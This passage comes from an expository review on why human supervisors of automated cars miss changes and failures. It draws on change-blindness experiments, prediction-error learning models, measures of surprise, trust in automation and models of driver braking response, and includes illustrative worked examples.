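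Further experiments ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that each photograph disappeared before people could fix it in memory, which takes roughly 400 milliseconds. But people found the changes hardly any faster when each version stayed on the screen for 560 milliseconds without a break. The second was that the flicker made the objects hard to see. In that case a hint would have helped little, yet people found the changes much faster when a word on the screen had named the altered object in advance.

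Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only in an object they are attending to. On their account, attended objects enter a fairly durable memory, while whatever appears next in the same place overwrites unattended ones. The viewers in the flicker task knew that something would change and had practised with examples, unlike most people in studies of inattentional blindness. Spreading attention across a scene may be enough to detect an object but does not seem to be enough to detect a change in one.

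The flicker task is easier than real supervision in one respect. Viewers who miss the change get another chance 0.64 seconds later, whereas a warning symbol may change only once.

### Splashes and slow fades

A brief visual interruption can make people miss a change even when it doesn't cover the thing that changes. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1996), in *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible*, showed people photographs in which a prominent object changed every 6.2 seconds. At the moment of each change, six small shapes appeared on the picture for 80 milliseconds, like mud hitting a windscreen, but none of them covered the object. People noticed the change immediately when there were no splashes, but with splashes it had to happen several times before they noticed it, and sometimes they took much longer.

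Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, point out that a blank screen might erase the viewer's memory of the first picture or draw attention away from the change. Splashes can cause change blindness even when they leave the changing object in view, so drawing attention away must be enough to cause it. Erasure may add to the effect, because people need fewer repetitions to find changes with splashes than with blanks.

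In *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'*, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) warn that drivers and people watching surveillance screens could miss dangerous events in full view if a small disturbance happens at the same time. A message appearing on a dashboard might be enough to hide a change in the traffic ahead.

Simons and colleagues found that people can miss a slow change even when nothing interrupts their view. One photograph dissolved into another over 12 seconds, so that an object gradually appeared, disappeared or changed colour. Other people saw the first photograph for 11.25 seconds, a grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. Everyone knew to look for a change and clicked where they thought it had happened. Each of these groups had 11 to 13 people, and a separate group of nine saw the photographs swap instantly.

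| Type of change | Found when instant | Found across a blank screen | Found during a 12-second fade | Guessed correctly without seeing any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| Object changes colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

The last column comes from people who saw only one photograph of each pair and guessed what would change. Lucky guesses therefore inflate the other figures. If the people who missed a fading colour guessed as well as they did, only about 14% found it without guessing, since (0.31 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.14. The size of the altered area barely correlated with how often people found the change.

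Oddly, people found colour changes less often when they could watch them happen. Simons and colleagues suspect that people watching a fade expect the change to catch their attention, so they make little effort to memorise the picture, whereas people who expect a blank know they will have to remember it. One woman in a pilot study worked this out herself, so she examined the photograph, closed her eyes until the fade was over, and then looked for the difference.

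Many road hazards develop gradually, such as thickening fog or a car edging towards the next lane. The image of the stopped Honda in San Antonio also grew very slowly for most of the time it was in view.

### Missing a change in someone you are talking to

People can miss a change in an object even when they are attending to it. In 1998 Simons and Levin published an experiment in which a man with a map asked 15 pedestrians on the Cornell University campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between him and the pedestrian. While the door blocked the view for about a second, the man swapped places with one of the carriers, who continued the conversation. The two men wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 centimetres and had clearly different voices, but only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the swap.

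The seven who noticed were all about the same age as the two men, 20 to 30, and those who missed the swap were older. Simons and Levin thought people might look for individual features in someone from their own social group, but register little more than the group when they see an outsider. To test this, they had the same two men dress as construction workers and approach 12 students. Only 4 noticed the swap. One woman who missed it said she had just seen a construction worker and had not taken in anything about him as an individual.

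The samples are small, and the pedestrians may have been looking at the map some of the time. But in an earlier experiment without that distraction, the same psychologists showed 40 people a short film in which a different actor replaced the only character after a cut, and only a third noticed.

People can notice a change in something they are attending to only if they have taken in the feature that changes. A supervisor may look at a control panel and register only that the machine is running. That is enough for most purposes, but the supervisor then has no memory of the machine's setting to compare with the panel a minute later.

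### Overconfidence about noticing

People greatly overestimate how well they would notice changes like these, an error psychologists call "change blindness blindness". Levin and colleagues (2000) showed people still pictures of a scene before and after a change and asked whether they would notice it. Most said they would notice changes that people rarely detect. Later work found the same overconfidence when people judged from videos of the changes.

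Direct experience doesn't stop people from overestimating how well they notice changes either. Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust (2011), in *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception*, describe a study by Scholl, Simons and Levin in which people did a change-detection task and then estimated how long they had been blind to each change. They still thought they had done considerably better than they had.

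One explanation is that people think of vision as being like a photograph, complete and accurate everywhere. Loussouarn and colleagues accept that this may be partly right, but it cannot explain why the same person's confidence varies from one picture to the next. They gave 40 students in Japan a flicker task in which the change began some seconds after the picture appeared. After finding the change, the students estimated when it had begun. If a change began at 8 seconds and a student found it at 20, the student had been blind to it for 12 seconds. A student who estimated that it had begun at 14 seconds would be acknowledging only half of that time.

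The researchers then gave the students false feedback, telling half of them that they had been blind for 50% of the actual time and the rest that they had been blind for 150% of it. The feedback changed how well the students thought they were doing overall, while the length of each search affected how they judged that trial.

Supervising a reliable machine also gives people overly positive feedback about how well they notice changes, since most of the changes they miss have no consequences. A year without trouble may make a driver more confident even if nothing that year tested whether the confidence was justified.

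People also underestimate how much it helps to look for a change. *Change blindness blindness*, a study of beliefs about detecting changes, found that people missed more changes when they were not searching for them, especially in complex scenes, but predicted that they would do equally well either way.

Anyone who agrees to supervise a machine makes a similar prediction about themselves. If they think they will notice a change, they have no reason to check the display regularly or memorise its settings. Hannon suggests public demonstrations to persuade people that they are susceptible to change blindness. The study by Scholl and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a demonstration would be enough. A fixed routine of checks would at least not depend on people judging their own abilities accurately.

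### Changes in traffic and on control-room screens

The flicker experiments are connected to driving because Rensink worked at a Nissan research laboratory. In *The Need for Attention to See Changes in Scenes*, published in the company's technical review, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) argue that attention matters as much as visibility, because drivers cannot see changes in their surroundings without it.

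Drivers direct their attention sensibly. Galpin, Underwood and Crundall found that people viewing driving scenes noticed changes relevant to driving more readily than irrelevant ones, and reacted much more slowly to changes towards the edge of their view than to changes near the centre. Le Moan and Pedersen (2019), in *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, tested 66 people on colour changes in 100 cartoon pictures. People found the change fastest in a scene with a traffic light, and the researchers think the light itself drew their attention. These habits work well in ordinary traffic but help less when the important change is in a place that rarely matters.

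Age also makes a difference. When Le Moan and Pedersen divided their participants into a fast group and a slow group, the fast group's average age was 29 and the slow group's was 39. In a study by Caird and colleagues, drivers aged 65 and over made more wrong decisions about a changing scene at an intersection than younger drivers.

More recent work has used moving scenes instead of still pictures. Kondyli's 2025 conference abstract, *Change Blindness and Anticipation in Naturalistic Driving*, describes an experiment in which 150 people drove through a virtual city and met events such as cars overtaking and pedestrians crossing. They missed more events in visually complex surroundings, though they partly compensated by prioritizing safety-critical ones. They also did worse when events came within about a second of each other. The abstract gives no detection rates, so the size of these effects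 is unclear. It also groups change blindness with inattentional blindness, because the two are difficult to separate in a moving scene.

A control room operator may have several screens to watch, and can miss a change each time they look from one to another. Researchers found that military command staff working with several screens were slow to identify changes correctly. The staff had to verify what they thought they had seen, and on some trials they were effectively guessing.

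Operators can also fail to notice that something is missing. Hannon describes a 2009 incident in which someone drove a vehicle onto a runway by mistake. The driver overlooked cues that he was in an unsafe place, and didn't notice that he wasn't seeing the cues he would have seen if he had followed the correct procedure. An expected sign that is missing produces no motion to attract attention, so a person has to remember that it should be there.

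### A dashboard icon that changes during a mirror check

A machine's mode is the setting that determines what it will do, and a person who misses a mode change goes on acting as if the old setting applied. Imagine a car with an icon that is green when the system is steering ("assist active") and grey when the driver must steer ("standby"). The car is travelling at 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second, when the system loses track of the lane markings and drops to standby. The times here are invented, but realistic enough to show how the change could get lost:

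1. The driver looks at the wing mirror for one second.
2. After 0.3 seconds, the icon turns grey. It is far from the centre of the driver's vision, and the driver is attending to a car in the mirror, so the small burst of motion attracts no attention.
3. After one second, the driver looks back at the road. The movement of the eyes shifts the whole image, and the icon has already stopped changing.
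4. From then on, the grey icon is as still as the green one was. The driver will discover the change only by looking at the icon for some other reason.

Unlike the viewers in the flicker task, a driver who looks straight at a clear icon can read what it means without remembering its previous colour. But nothing prompts the driver to look. A driver who checks the icon every 20 seconds will take 10 seconds on average to discover a change that comes at a random moment. At 70 mph, the car covers about 310 metres in that time.

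The car may not stay in its lane that long. If it is pointing half a degree away from the direction of the lane, it moves sideways at about 0.27 metres per second and will cross a line 0.9 metres away in just over three seconds. The driver is therefore likely to notice the drift before the icon. But the drift is also gradual, and a driver who missed the small change on the dashboard may have an expectation mismatch, in which they think the system is still steering and wait for it to correct the error.

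### Display designs that restore the signal

Designers can restore the lost motion by making the icon flash or move, but the signal has to continue until the driver is likely to be looking. In the example, a half-second flash would start and finish during the mirror check. A three-second flash would continue for 2.3 seconds after the driver looked back at the road, and one that lasted until the driver responded would be even safer. Slow fades are a bad choice for anything important, because people often missed them in Simons and colleagues' experiments. Those fades lasted 12 seconds, though, so the results do not show that a half-second fade would be harmful.

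Adding a new symbol instead of removing an old one may also help. Some experiments have found that people notice an object appearing more readily than one disappearing, but Simons and colleagues found no reliable difference. With their fades and blank screens combined, people detected 58% of additions and 62% of deletions.

Sounds and vibrations work wherever the driver is looking, but people can miss changes in vibration too, as Riggs and colleagues found in 2016. They tested three ways to help people notice when a pattern of vibrations changed, and all three helped. The two most effective were used after a person had missed a change. One made the vibration stronger, and the other presented the old and new intensities one after the other without a gap, so the person could compare them easily without relying on memory.

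A list of recent changes on the screen serves the same purpose for an operator with many symbols to watch. Hannon reports that, in research on display tasks, such a change history reduced the number of changes people missed. It suits a control room better than a car, because a driver would have to look away from the road to read it. A short message such as "Steering assist off" would work better for a driver.

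Indirect evidence suggests that a specific message would work better than a general alarm. When Rensink and colleagues named the altered object in advance and the hint was always right, people found marginal changes about as fast as central ones. Kondyli found that visual cues improved detection and reaction times in the virtual city. Neither experiment tested mode icons, and people in the flicker task read the hint before they started searching and had nothing else to do.

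Each new flash or pop-up alert could act as a splash that hides a change elsewhere, which is one reason to reduce clutter and reserve strong signals for changes that require action. Hannon's review found that alerts helped novices most and that adding a speech interface sometimes made performance worse. It recommends research on how to combine clutter reduction, change histories, sound and animation, so in 2009 there was some evidence for individual measures but no established guidelines.

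Hannon also reports on measures that do not involve the display. Teams detected more changes than individuals, particularly when their members talked to one another. In the earlier example of 40 symbols, one operator keeping track of four at random would catch a hidden change 10% of the time. Two operators each doing this would catch it 19% of the time, and somewhat more often if they divided the screen between them. Teaching people which changes to look for and letting them practise had mixed results, but telling them to watch for changes in unexpected places improved their performance.

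## How surprise directs attention and learning

A driver who misses a change on the dashboard usually suffers no consequences, and so learns nothing about the car or their own eyesight. Research on learning suggests that people and animals learn mainly from prediction errors, the differences between what they expected and what happened, and that attention determines how much they learn from each error. On this account, a machine that nearly always works gives its supervisor few errors to learn from and little reason to attend to the next one.

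### Learning from prediction errors

In 1972 Rescorla and Wagner published a rule that psychologists still use as a starting point. It describes how a cue, such as a light, comes to predict an outcome, such as food. V is the strength of the prediction. After each trial, V changes for every cue that was present:

ΔV = β(R − ΣV)

R is the outcome, 1 if the food arrives and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the combined prediction of all the cues present, so R − ΣV is the prediction error. β is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that stays the same from trial to trial. (Rescorla and Wagner used separate rates for the cue and the outcome, and β is their product.)

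Because all the cues share one error, an animal should learn nothing about a cue that adds no information. Suppose a light already predicts juice perfectly (V = 1), and a tone is then added. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so V for the tone stays at zero. Psychologists call this blocking. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that found blocking in monkeys. Two new cues preceded the same amount of juice, but one was paired with a familiar predictor of juice and the other with a cue that was also new. The monkeys later responded less to the cue that had been paired with the familiar predictor.

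Brain cells that release dopamine behave much as the rule predicts. They fire in a burst when a reward is unexpected, respond very little when it is expected, and fire less than usual when an expected reward fails to arrive. Researchers have also tested whether these signals cause learning, using rats whose dopamine cells they could switch on or off with light. Switching the cells on as the reward arrived made the rats learn about a cue that blocking would normally have left meaningless. When the researchers briefly switched the cells off, the rats received exactly the food they expected but afterwards responded less to the cues for it, as if the food had disappointed them.

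Some psychologists think that animals learn about a blocked cue but do not show it, because they compare it with the stronger cue presented with it. In some experiments, animals began responding to the blocked cue after they learned that the stronger one no longer predicted anything. Nasser and colleagues call the evidence contradictory, but they think the experiments with light favour a true effect on learning.

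Blocking suggests a problem for dashboard design, although none of these experiments involved cars. A dashboard might have an icon that lights up when the radar has detected a vehicle ahead. A driver who already expects the car to brake whenever the cruise control is on gets no new information from the icon on an ordinary day, so they may never learn that an unlit icon is a warning.

### Which cues get attention

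The Rescorla-Wagner model uses a fixed learning rate, but people and animals learn faster about some cues than others, partly because of what those cues predicted in the past. Mackintosh (1975) and Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed that the attention a cue receives in learning, called its associability (α), changes with experience, but they disagree about what raises it.

For Mackintosh, attention goes to good predictors. α for cue A rises when A predicted the outcome better than the other cues present, whose prediction is V_X:

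α_A rises if |R − V_A| < |R − V_X|, and otherwise falls

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error counts. For Pearce and Hall, attention goes to cues that have lately led to surprises, so α depends on the error in the previous trial:

α_A on this trial = |R − ΣV| on the last trial

*Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye* contrasts the two theories using cues followed by a reward on 0%, 50% or 100% of trials. Mackintosh's theory predicts more attention to the 0% and 100% cues, because they are informative. Pearce and Hall's theory predicts more attention to the 50% cue, because its outcome remains surprising.

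Attending to reliable cues and attending to uncertain ones could each be a sensible use of limited attention. In *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning*, Chao, McGregor and Sanderson (2020) use the example of a radiologist, who works efficiently by attending to features that reliably indicate disease. But a radiologist who ignored every feature of uncertain meaning would sometimes misdiagnose patients.

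Experimenters measure associability by pairing a familiar cue with a new outcome and seeing how quickly the animal or person learns the connection. Animal experiments support both theories, depending on the procedure. Increases in associability caused by uncertainty seem to require the amygdala, while changes caused by predictiveness seem to require part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

Chao and colleagues cite a review that lists 18 articles showing that people learn faster about good predictors. The human evidence for Pearce and Hall's theory is much weaker. One study found that people learned more readily about uncertain cues, but a similar study did not, and unpublished attempts to replicate the result failed. In another experiment, people looked longer at uncertain cues but later learned faster about predictive ones. Where people look is therefore an unreliable guide to what they learn,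 as it is to what they notice.

Chao and colleagues' experiments may explain some of the disagreement. People first learned which outcomes followed various pairs of cues. Some cues were predictive, always preceding the same outcome, and others were uncertain, preceding two outcomes equally often. When the researchers then introduced new outcomes, people learned more about the uncertain cues if there were few of them, and more about the predictive cues if there were many uncertain ones. Chao and colleagues suggest that people explore uncertain cues when the task is simple enough and otherwise rely on the cues they already understand.

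Many theorists have combined the two ideas. *Statistical Regularities Attract Attention when Task-Relevant* describes a proposal that people have two attentional systems, one for each. In *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning*, a model combining the ideas also fit a chemical signal in the brains of mice. The mice learned to respond to one odour and withhold their response to another. The signal for the first odour grew and stayed strong, as expected for a useful predictor, while the signal for the second grew and then faded.

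### A worked example with a car that brakes

The most common hybrid combines Rescorla and Wagner's prediction error with Pearce and Hall's associability:

V ← V + κ·α·δ

α ← η·|δ| + (1 − η)·α

The arrow means "becomes". The other symbols are:

- V, the strength of the prediction, from 0 to 1
- δ, the prediction error, equal to R − V
- R, what happened, 1 or 0
- α, the cue's associability, from 0 to 1
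- κ (kappa), a fixed number from 0 to 1 that sets the overall speed of learning
- η (eta), a fixed number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the latest error changes α

Both lines use the old values of V and α, so an error changes V according to how much attention the cue was already receiving, and changes attention only for the next occasion.

Suppose a new driver is learning whether "the car brakes for obstacles". V starts at 0.5 because the driver has no idea, and α starts at 1 because everything about the car is new. Let κ be 0.5 and η be 0.3. These values are invented. The car brakes for the first obstacle, so R = 1 and δ = 0.5:

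V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75

α = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85

The table continues through 20 successes and gives two versions of the 21st obstacle, for which the car does not brake.

| Event | δ | V afterwards | α afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st success | +0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2nd success | +0.25 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 5th success | +0.07 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 10th success | +0.04 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
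| 20th success | +0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Failure, noticed | −0.97 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Failure, missed | none | 0.97 | 0.03 |

As the surprises stop, α shrinks to 3% of its starting value. The driver then learns nothing from a failure they miss, because there is no δ to put into either line. They may even count the failure as a success. If the other vehicle moves and the driver looks up to find the road clear, they may assume that the car dealt with it, and V rises slightly. A careful driver who brakes first also does not learn what the car would have done.

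The noticed failure hardly changes V either. The error is nearly as large as it can be, but α was so low that V falls by only about 0.015. The failure mainly raises α tenfold, so the next event counts for more. After a second failure in a row, V drops to 0.81, and after a third to 0.60. If the car instead brakes normally for the four obstacles after the first failure, V returns to its value before the failure.

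This result depends heavily on the order of the two steps. If α rose in time to affect learning from the same event, V would fall straight to 0.82.

The rule also implies that α stays lowest for the most reliable machines. If a car brakes for a proportion p of obstacles and V has settled near p, the error is 1 − p after a success and p after a failure. The average size of the error, and so the average α, is about 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for a car that brakes for half of obstacles, 0.18 for one that brakes for 90%, and 0.02 for one that brakes for 99%.

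Researchers have used the hybrid rule to describe how people learn, but mostly how they learn about unpleasant outcomes in the laboratory. *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning* fits it to how much people sweat when they see a cue for pain. *L-DOPA modulates activity in the vmPFC, nucleus accumbens, and VTA* fits it to how people's expectations change when an unpleasant outcome stops occurring. Li, Schiller and colleagues (2011) found in *Differential roles of human striatum and amygdala in associative learning* that amygdala activity tracked the model's estimates of associability.

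The brain evidence can be interpreted in other ways. *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning* found that amygdala activity reflected how precise people's predictions were, as estimated by a model that also accounted for when the rules of the task were likely to reverse. This signal had almost no correlation with Pearce and Hall's associability.

The car example therefore mixes tested claims with inference:

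| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Prediction errors drive learning | Tested, including by switching dopamine cells on and off in rats |
| Attention to a cue falls as its outcome becomes predictable and rises after an error | Tested in animals, with mixed results in people |
| The hybrid rule describes human learning | Partly tested, by fitting it to sweating, expectations and brain activity |
| A driver's expectations of a car follow the same rule | Inference |
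| A low α makes the driver watch the car less | Inference, because α is a learning rate and may not control where people look |
| A missed failure leaves V and α unchanged | Follows from the rule, but these experiments did not test it |

### Measures of surprise

In the hybrid rule, surprise is the size of an error, |δ|, regardless of how sure the person was. Other measures are based on the probabilities that a person assigns to events or to explanations of them.

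The simplest is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, −log P. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Itti and Baldi proposed Bayesian surprise instead, which measures how much an event changes a person's beliefs. Let P(M) be the person's belief in each possible model M of the world before the event D, and P(M|D) the belief afterwards. As Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, explain, Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

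Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M|D) · log[P(M|D) / P(M)]

An improbable event can leave beliefs unchanged. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, imagine parking at a shopping mall next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. This is extremely unlikely but not surprising, because nobody expected any particular car. The same BMW would be surprising in a company car park if a red car had been in that space every morning.

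Faraji and colleagues therefore proposed confidence-corrected surprise, which takes into account how committed a person is to a belief. It compares the current belief, π(M), with the belief that the event alone would produce in someone who had started with no preference between the models, p̂(M):

Confidence-corrected surprise = Σ π(M) · log[π(M) / p̂(M)]

In one of their examples, two colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One is fairly sure it will be the first candidate, and the other has no opinion. Both give the second candidate a 25% chance. If the second candidate wins, Shannon surprise is the same for both colleagues, but confidence-corrected surprise is larger for the one who expected the first candidate.

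The measures can give very different values for the same automation failure. Suppose a car is either good, braking for 99% of obstacles, or poor, braking for 50%. Three drivers see it fail to brake once. The calculations below are illustrative.

| Driver's belief that the car is good | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 bits | 0.9 bits | 1.9 bits |
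| 95% | 4.9 bits | 2.3 bits | 5.1 bits |
| Practically 100% | 6.6 bits | 0.0 bits | 5.7 bits |

The failure lowers the second driver's belief that the car is good from 95% to 28%. The third driver finds the failure just as startling but treats it as the one obstacle in a hundred that even a good car misses, so their belief doesn't change and Bayesian surprise is zero. This conclusion can be reasonable after a long run of successes, but it might also lead a driver to dismiss the only warning they will get.

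Faraji and colleagues also derive a rule in which surprise speeds up learning from the surprising event itself, whereas in the hybrid rule it mainly affects learning from the next event. They tested their rule on simulated learners in a prediction task and a maze, so the results do not establish how drivers behave.

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of surprise. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 definitions and sort them into four groups. Unlike the measures above, those in one group measure how likely it is that the world has changed. A driver whose car fails to brake the day after a software update has more reason to suspect a change than one whose car fails without a recent update. The first driver should discard some of what they have learned about the car, while the second may be right to average the failure in with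 their earlier experience.

### Why surprising things go unseen

An improbable event probably surprises people only after the brain has processed it far enough to find that it conflicts with a prediction. This would explain why half of the people counting basketball passes miss a gorilla, even if surprise attracts attention. They are making predictions about the white team and the ball, and those predictions keep coming true.

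How much a person must process something before it surprises them depends on the prediction it conflicts with. A sudden movement at the edge of a person's view conflicts with the expectation that nothing there is moving, so it can attract attention before the person knows what it is. A stationary gun on a dashboard conflicts with a prediction about what people keep there, so an officer has to recognise it before it can be surprising.

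This also helps explain why a blank screen or a splash hides a change. Each produces its own prediction errors, which compete with the one from the change.

People may miss a slow change because their predictions keep up with it. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues found something similar when they measured surprise in recorded traffic, using software that compares what is happening with an earlier prediction. The peaks in surprise were smaller when the predictions were more recent, because less had changed since the software made them. A person who updates their idea of a scene every second would likewise find little surprising in any one second of a gradual fade.

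The search experiment by Ernst and colleagues also fits this account. People who missed the circle after it became easy to find had apparently not processed the rings in a way that would reveal the larger gaps.

None of these experiments measured the prediction errors of people who failed to notice something, so the explanation is still an inference. Nartker and colleagues' finding that unattended objects leave weak traces complicates it. A weak trace might produce a prediction error too small to redirect attention by itself. If so, surprise would come in degrees, and people would miss an object when the error stayed below some threshold.

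These findings create a circular problem for a supervisor, because a failure can correct a driver's belief that the car needs no watching only if the driver is watching closely enough to notice the failure. The NTSB's account of the San Antonio crash gives no sign that the car's failure to brake surprised the driver, who may not have had time to notice it.

### Trust as a learned prediction

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In the car example, V is one part of trust, the expectation based on the machine's past performance. Lee and See also include the person's understanding of how the machine works and what its designers intended it to do. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

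The hybrid rule predicts that when a person first notices a failure, trust should dip slightly and attention should rise a lot, and that both should return to their old levels if the machine then works correctly. In Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, operators' trust fell after a fault and then recovered gradually, which supports the predicted recovery. But people who have just been frightened may lose much more trust than the rule predicts. The rule doesn't account for danger, so R is 0 whether the car brushes a traffic cone or nearly kills somebody, unless the modeller gives worse outcomes a larger value.

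What the driver has learned to predict also matters. The San Antonio driver's cruise control had presumably slowed for moving traffic many times, although it ignored stationary vehicles at high speed. If a driver has a single V for "obstacles", every success with a slowing lorry strengthens the belief that the car will also brake for a parked one. Paying closer attention to those successes would have strengthened the false belief further. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how far trust distinguishes between parts of a system and between occasions. Drivers can learn that distinction from experience only if they encounter both cases the system handles and cases it doesn't.

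People can also learn without experiencing an error. Nasser and colleagues note that animals respond differently to a cue after its reward has been devalued elsewhere, even if they have never received the devalued reward after that cue. The animals must therefore have some model of what leads to what. Drivers have this ability too, so a sentence about stationary vehicles in the owner's manual could in principle teach them what they would otherwise learn from a crash. The manual for the car in the San Antonio crash did not include such a sentence for the relevant speeds.

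Someone who reads such a warning may still act on their daily experience, which contradicts it. The learning rules suggest that people will not check a reliable machine often enough, but experiments on complacency are needed to test this.

### How quickly a surprised driver responds

Surprise may also determine when a driver brakes. Engineers often assume that drivers have a fixed reaction time, but real drivers respond faster when a conflict develops faster. Engström and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo have tried to explain this by treating a response as a change of belief. The driver expects the car ahead to carry on, and acts once enough evidence against this has built up.

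In the simplest version of what psychologists call evidence accumulation, a driver responds when the total evidence reaches a threshold, such as 1 unit. If evidence arrives at 2 units a second, the driver responds after half a second. If it arrives at half a unit a second, the response takes 2 seconds, so no fixed reaction time could match both cases. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of evidence accumulation models, reports that a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than human drivers did in real near misses.

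Measuring surprise in real traffic requires a prediction to compare with what happens. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict where each vehicle would go. They applied four measures of surprise to two events that Waymo's cars had recorded, one in which a car cut in suddenly and one in which a car stopped abruptly during a right turn. They expected surprise to peak at about the time of each manoeuvre. Shannon surprise performed poorly on the stopping car. One of their own measures, Antithesis, responds only when an outcome that had seemed unlikely becomes more likely. It stayed at zero more often than Bayesian surprise did when nothing unusual was happening.

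Two hand-picked events are enough to show that the method can work, but not how well it works in general. The method also calculates surprise using software that monitors the scene continuously, so it may give a high value for a manoeuvre that doesn't surprise a driver who is reading a map at the time.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, went further and simulated the driver. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience which holds that living things act so as to keep surprise low over time. The simulated driver repeats these steps:

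1. It estimates the other vehicle's motion from the size and growth of its image. It cannot detect growth below a certain rate.
2. It predicts what the other vehicle may do, assuming at first that the vehicle will obey the rules of the road.
3. It works out how badly its current plan is likely to turn out, and adds this to a running total of surprise.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan, such as braking or swerving. Until then it continues with the old one.

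In one simulated run, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 1.5 seconds apart, when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move between the pedals, so it began to slow down 1.4 seconds after the car ahead started braking. Across 896 runs, the simulated driver took longer to brake when the gap between the cars was larger, as people do, although its braking time levelled off at about 1 second for the shortest gaps.

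The simulation also reproduced a human failure. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car suddenly veered towards the participant's lane. People usually escaped if it crossed their path steeply or came only partway into their lane. When it came straight at them, most crashed, apparently because they could not tell where it was going. The simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of runs when the car came straight at it, and in 51.6% of such runs when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans. The simulation reproduced the timing of people's steering less well. When the other car came only partway into the lane, the simulated driver typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

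These results are impressive for a single model, but the researchers adjusted its parameters by hand to match human behaviour in both scenarios. They then used the same parameters for a third scenario, at an intersection, which is a better test. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, which has a practical interest in the results. According to *Knowing When to Move*, companies already use models of this kind as a benchmark for judging whether automated cars avoid collisions as well as people do.

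The model also uses "surprise" more broadly than usual. Its running total measures how far the expected future departs from what the driver wants, so a driver who sees a crash coming and is not at all astonished would count as very surprised. An earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), states that the total accumulates without random noise and mentions gradual decay as a possible addition. Without decay, a small surprise counts as much a minute later as it did at the time. This may matter little in a scenario that lasts a few seconds, but it would be implausible over an hour of supervision.

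Despite these weaknesses, the model may explain why supervisors respond late. In San Antonio, the Honda's image grew about 0.02 degrees per second when it first came into view and about 0.3 degrees per second when the Ford was three seconds away. Even an attentive driver would have had little evidence to accumulate at first. And a supervisor who believes the car will brake predicts no collision, so an obstacle's image can grow in plain view without adding to the accumulated evidence. This would be an expectation mismatch. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite a model by Piccinini and colleagues that uses such mismatches to predict how drivers respond when adaptive cruise control fails without warning.

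### Surprise as difficulty of explanation

People are surprised when their predictions fail, but also by events they had made no predictions about. In *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, Foster and Keane (2013) argue that an event is surprising when it is hard to explain. Losing a wallet is less surprising than losing the belt you put on this morning, because people know several ways to lose a wallet.

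In one study, 40 students read nine short stories and rated the endings from 1 (not surprised) to 7 (very surprised). In one story, a woman goes for a swim and then notices that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Endings with a familiar explanation, such as the red skin, averaged 3.92, while those without one, such as the turquoise skin, averaged 5.73. Half of the students explained each ending before rating it, and the other half answered simple questions about the story. The students who gave explanations were less surprised, averaging 4.40 compared with 5.27.

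Foster and Keane accept that theories based on probability also predict the difference between the endings, because red skin is more probable than turquoise skin. The effect of explaining is harder for those theories to account for, since the students read the same endings whether or not they were asked to explain them. But a defender could reply that thinking of an explanation makes an event seem more probable, and Foster and Keane expect replies of this kind. The students also rated the stories at leisure, so the experiment provides little evidence about what makes a driver look up from a screen, which happens before the driver has time to explain anything.

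Both theories may be right, but about different moments. A prediction error could interrupt what a person is doing, and the search for an explanation could then determine how surprised they feel and what they learn. Suppose a driver notices that the car has failed to brake for a stopped van. A driver who accepts the ready-made explanation that the sun was in the camera may feel less surprised and go on trusting the car in cloudy weather. A driver who concludes that the car cannot detect stationary vehicles at that speed would watch for every stopped vehicle on a fast road. The prediction error is the same in both cases, so the hybrid rule would give the same V, even though only the second driver has learned what they need to know.

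## How detection declines when little goes wrong

If the learning rules hold for drivers, people will check a reliable car too rarely. Psychologists were studying people who watch for rare events long before those rules existed, and they have found three separate effects: people detect less the longer they watch, they miss a larger share of events when events are rare, and they look less often at a machine that has proved reliable. A driver on a quiet motorway faces all three at once, but the effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

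### Time on watch

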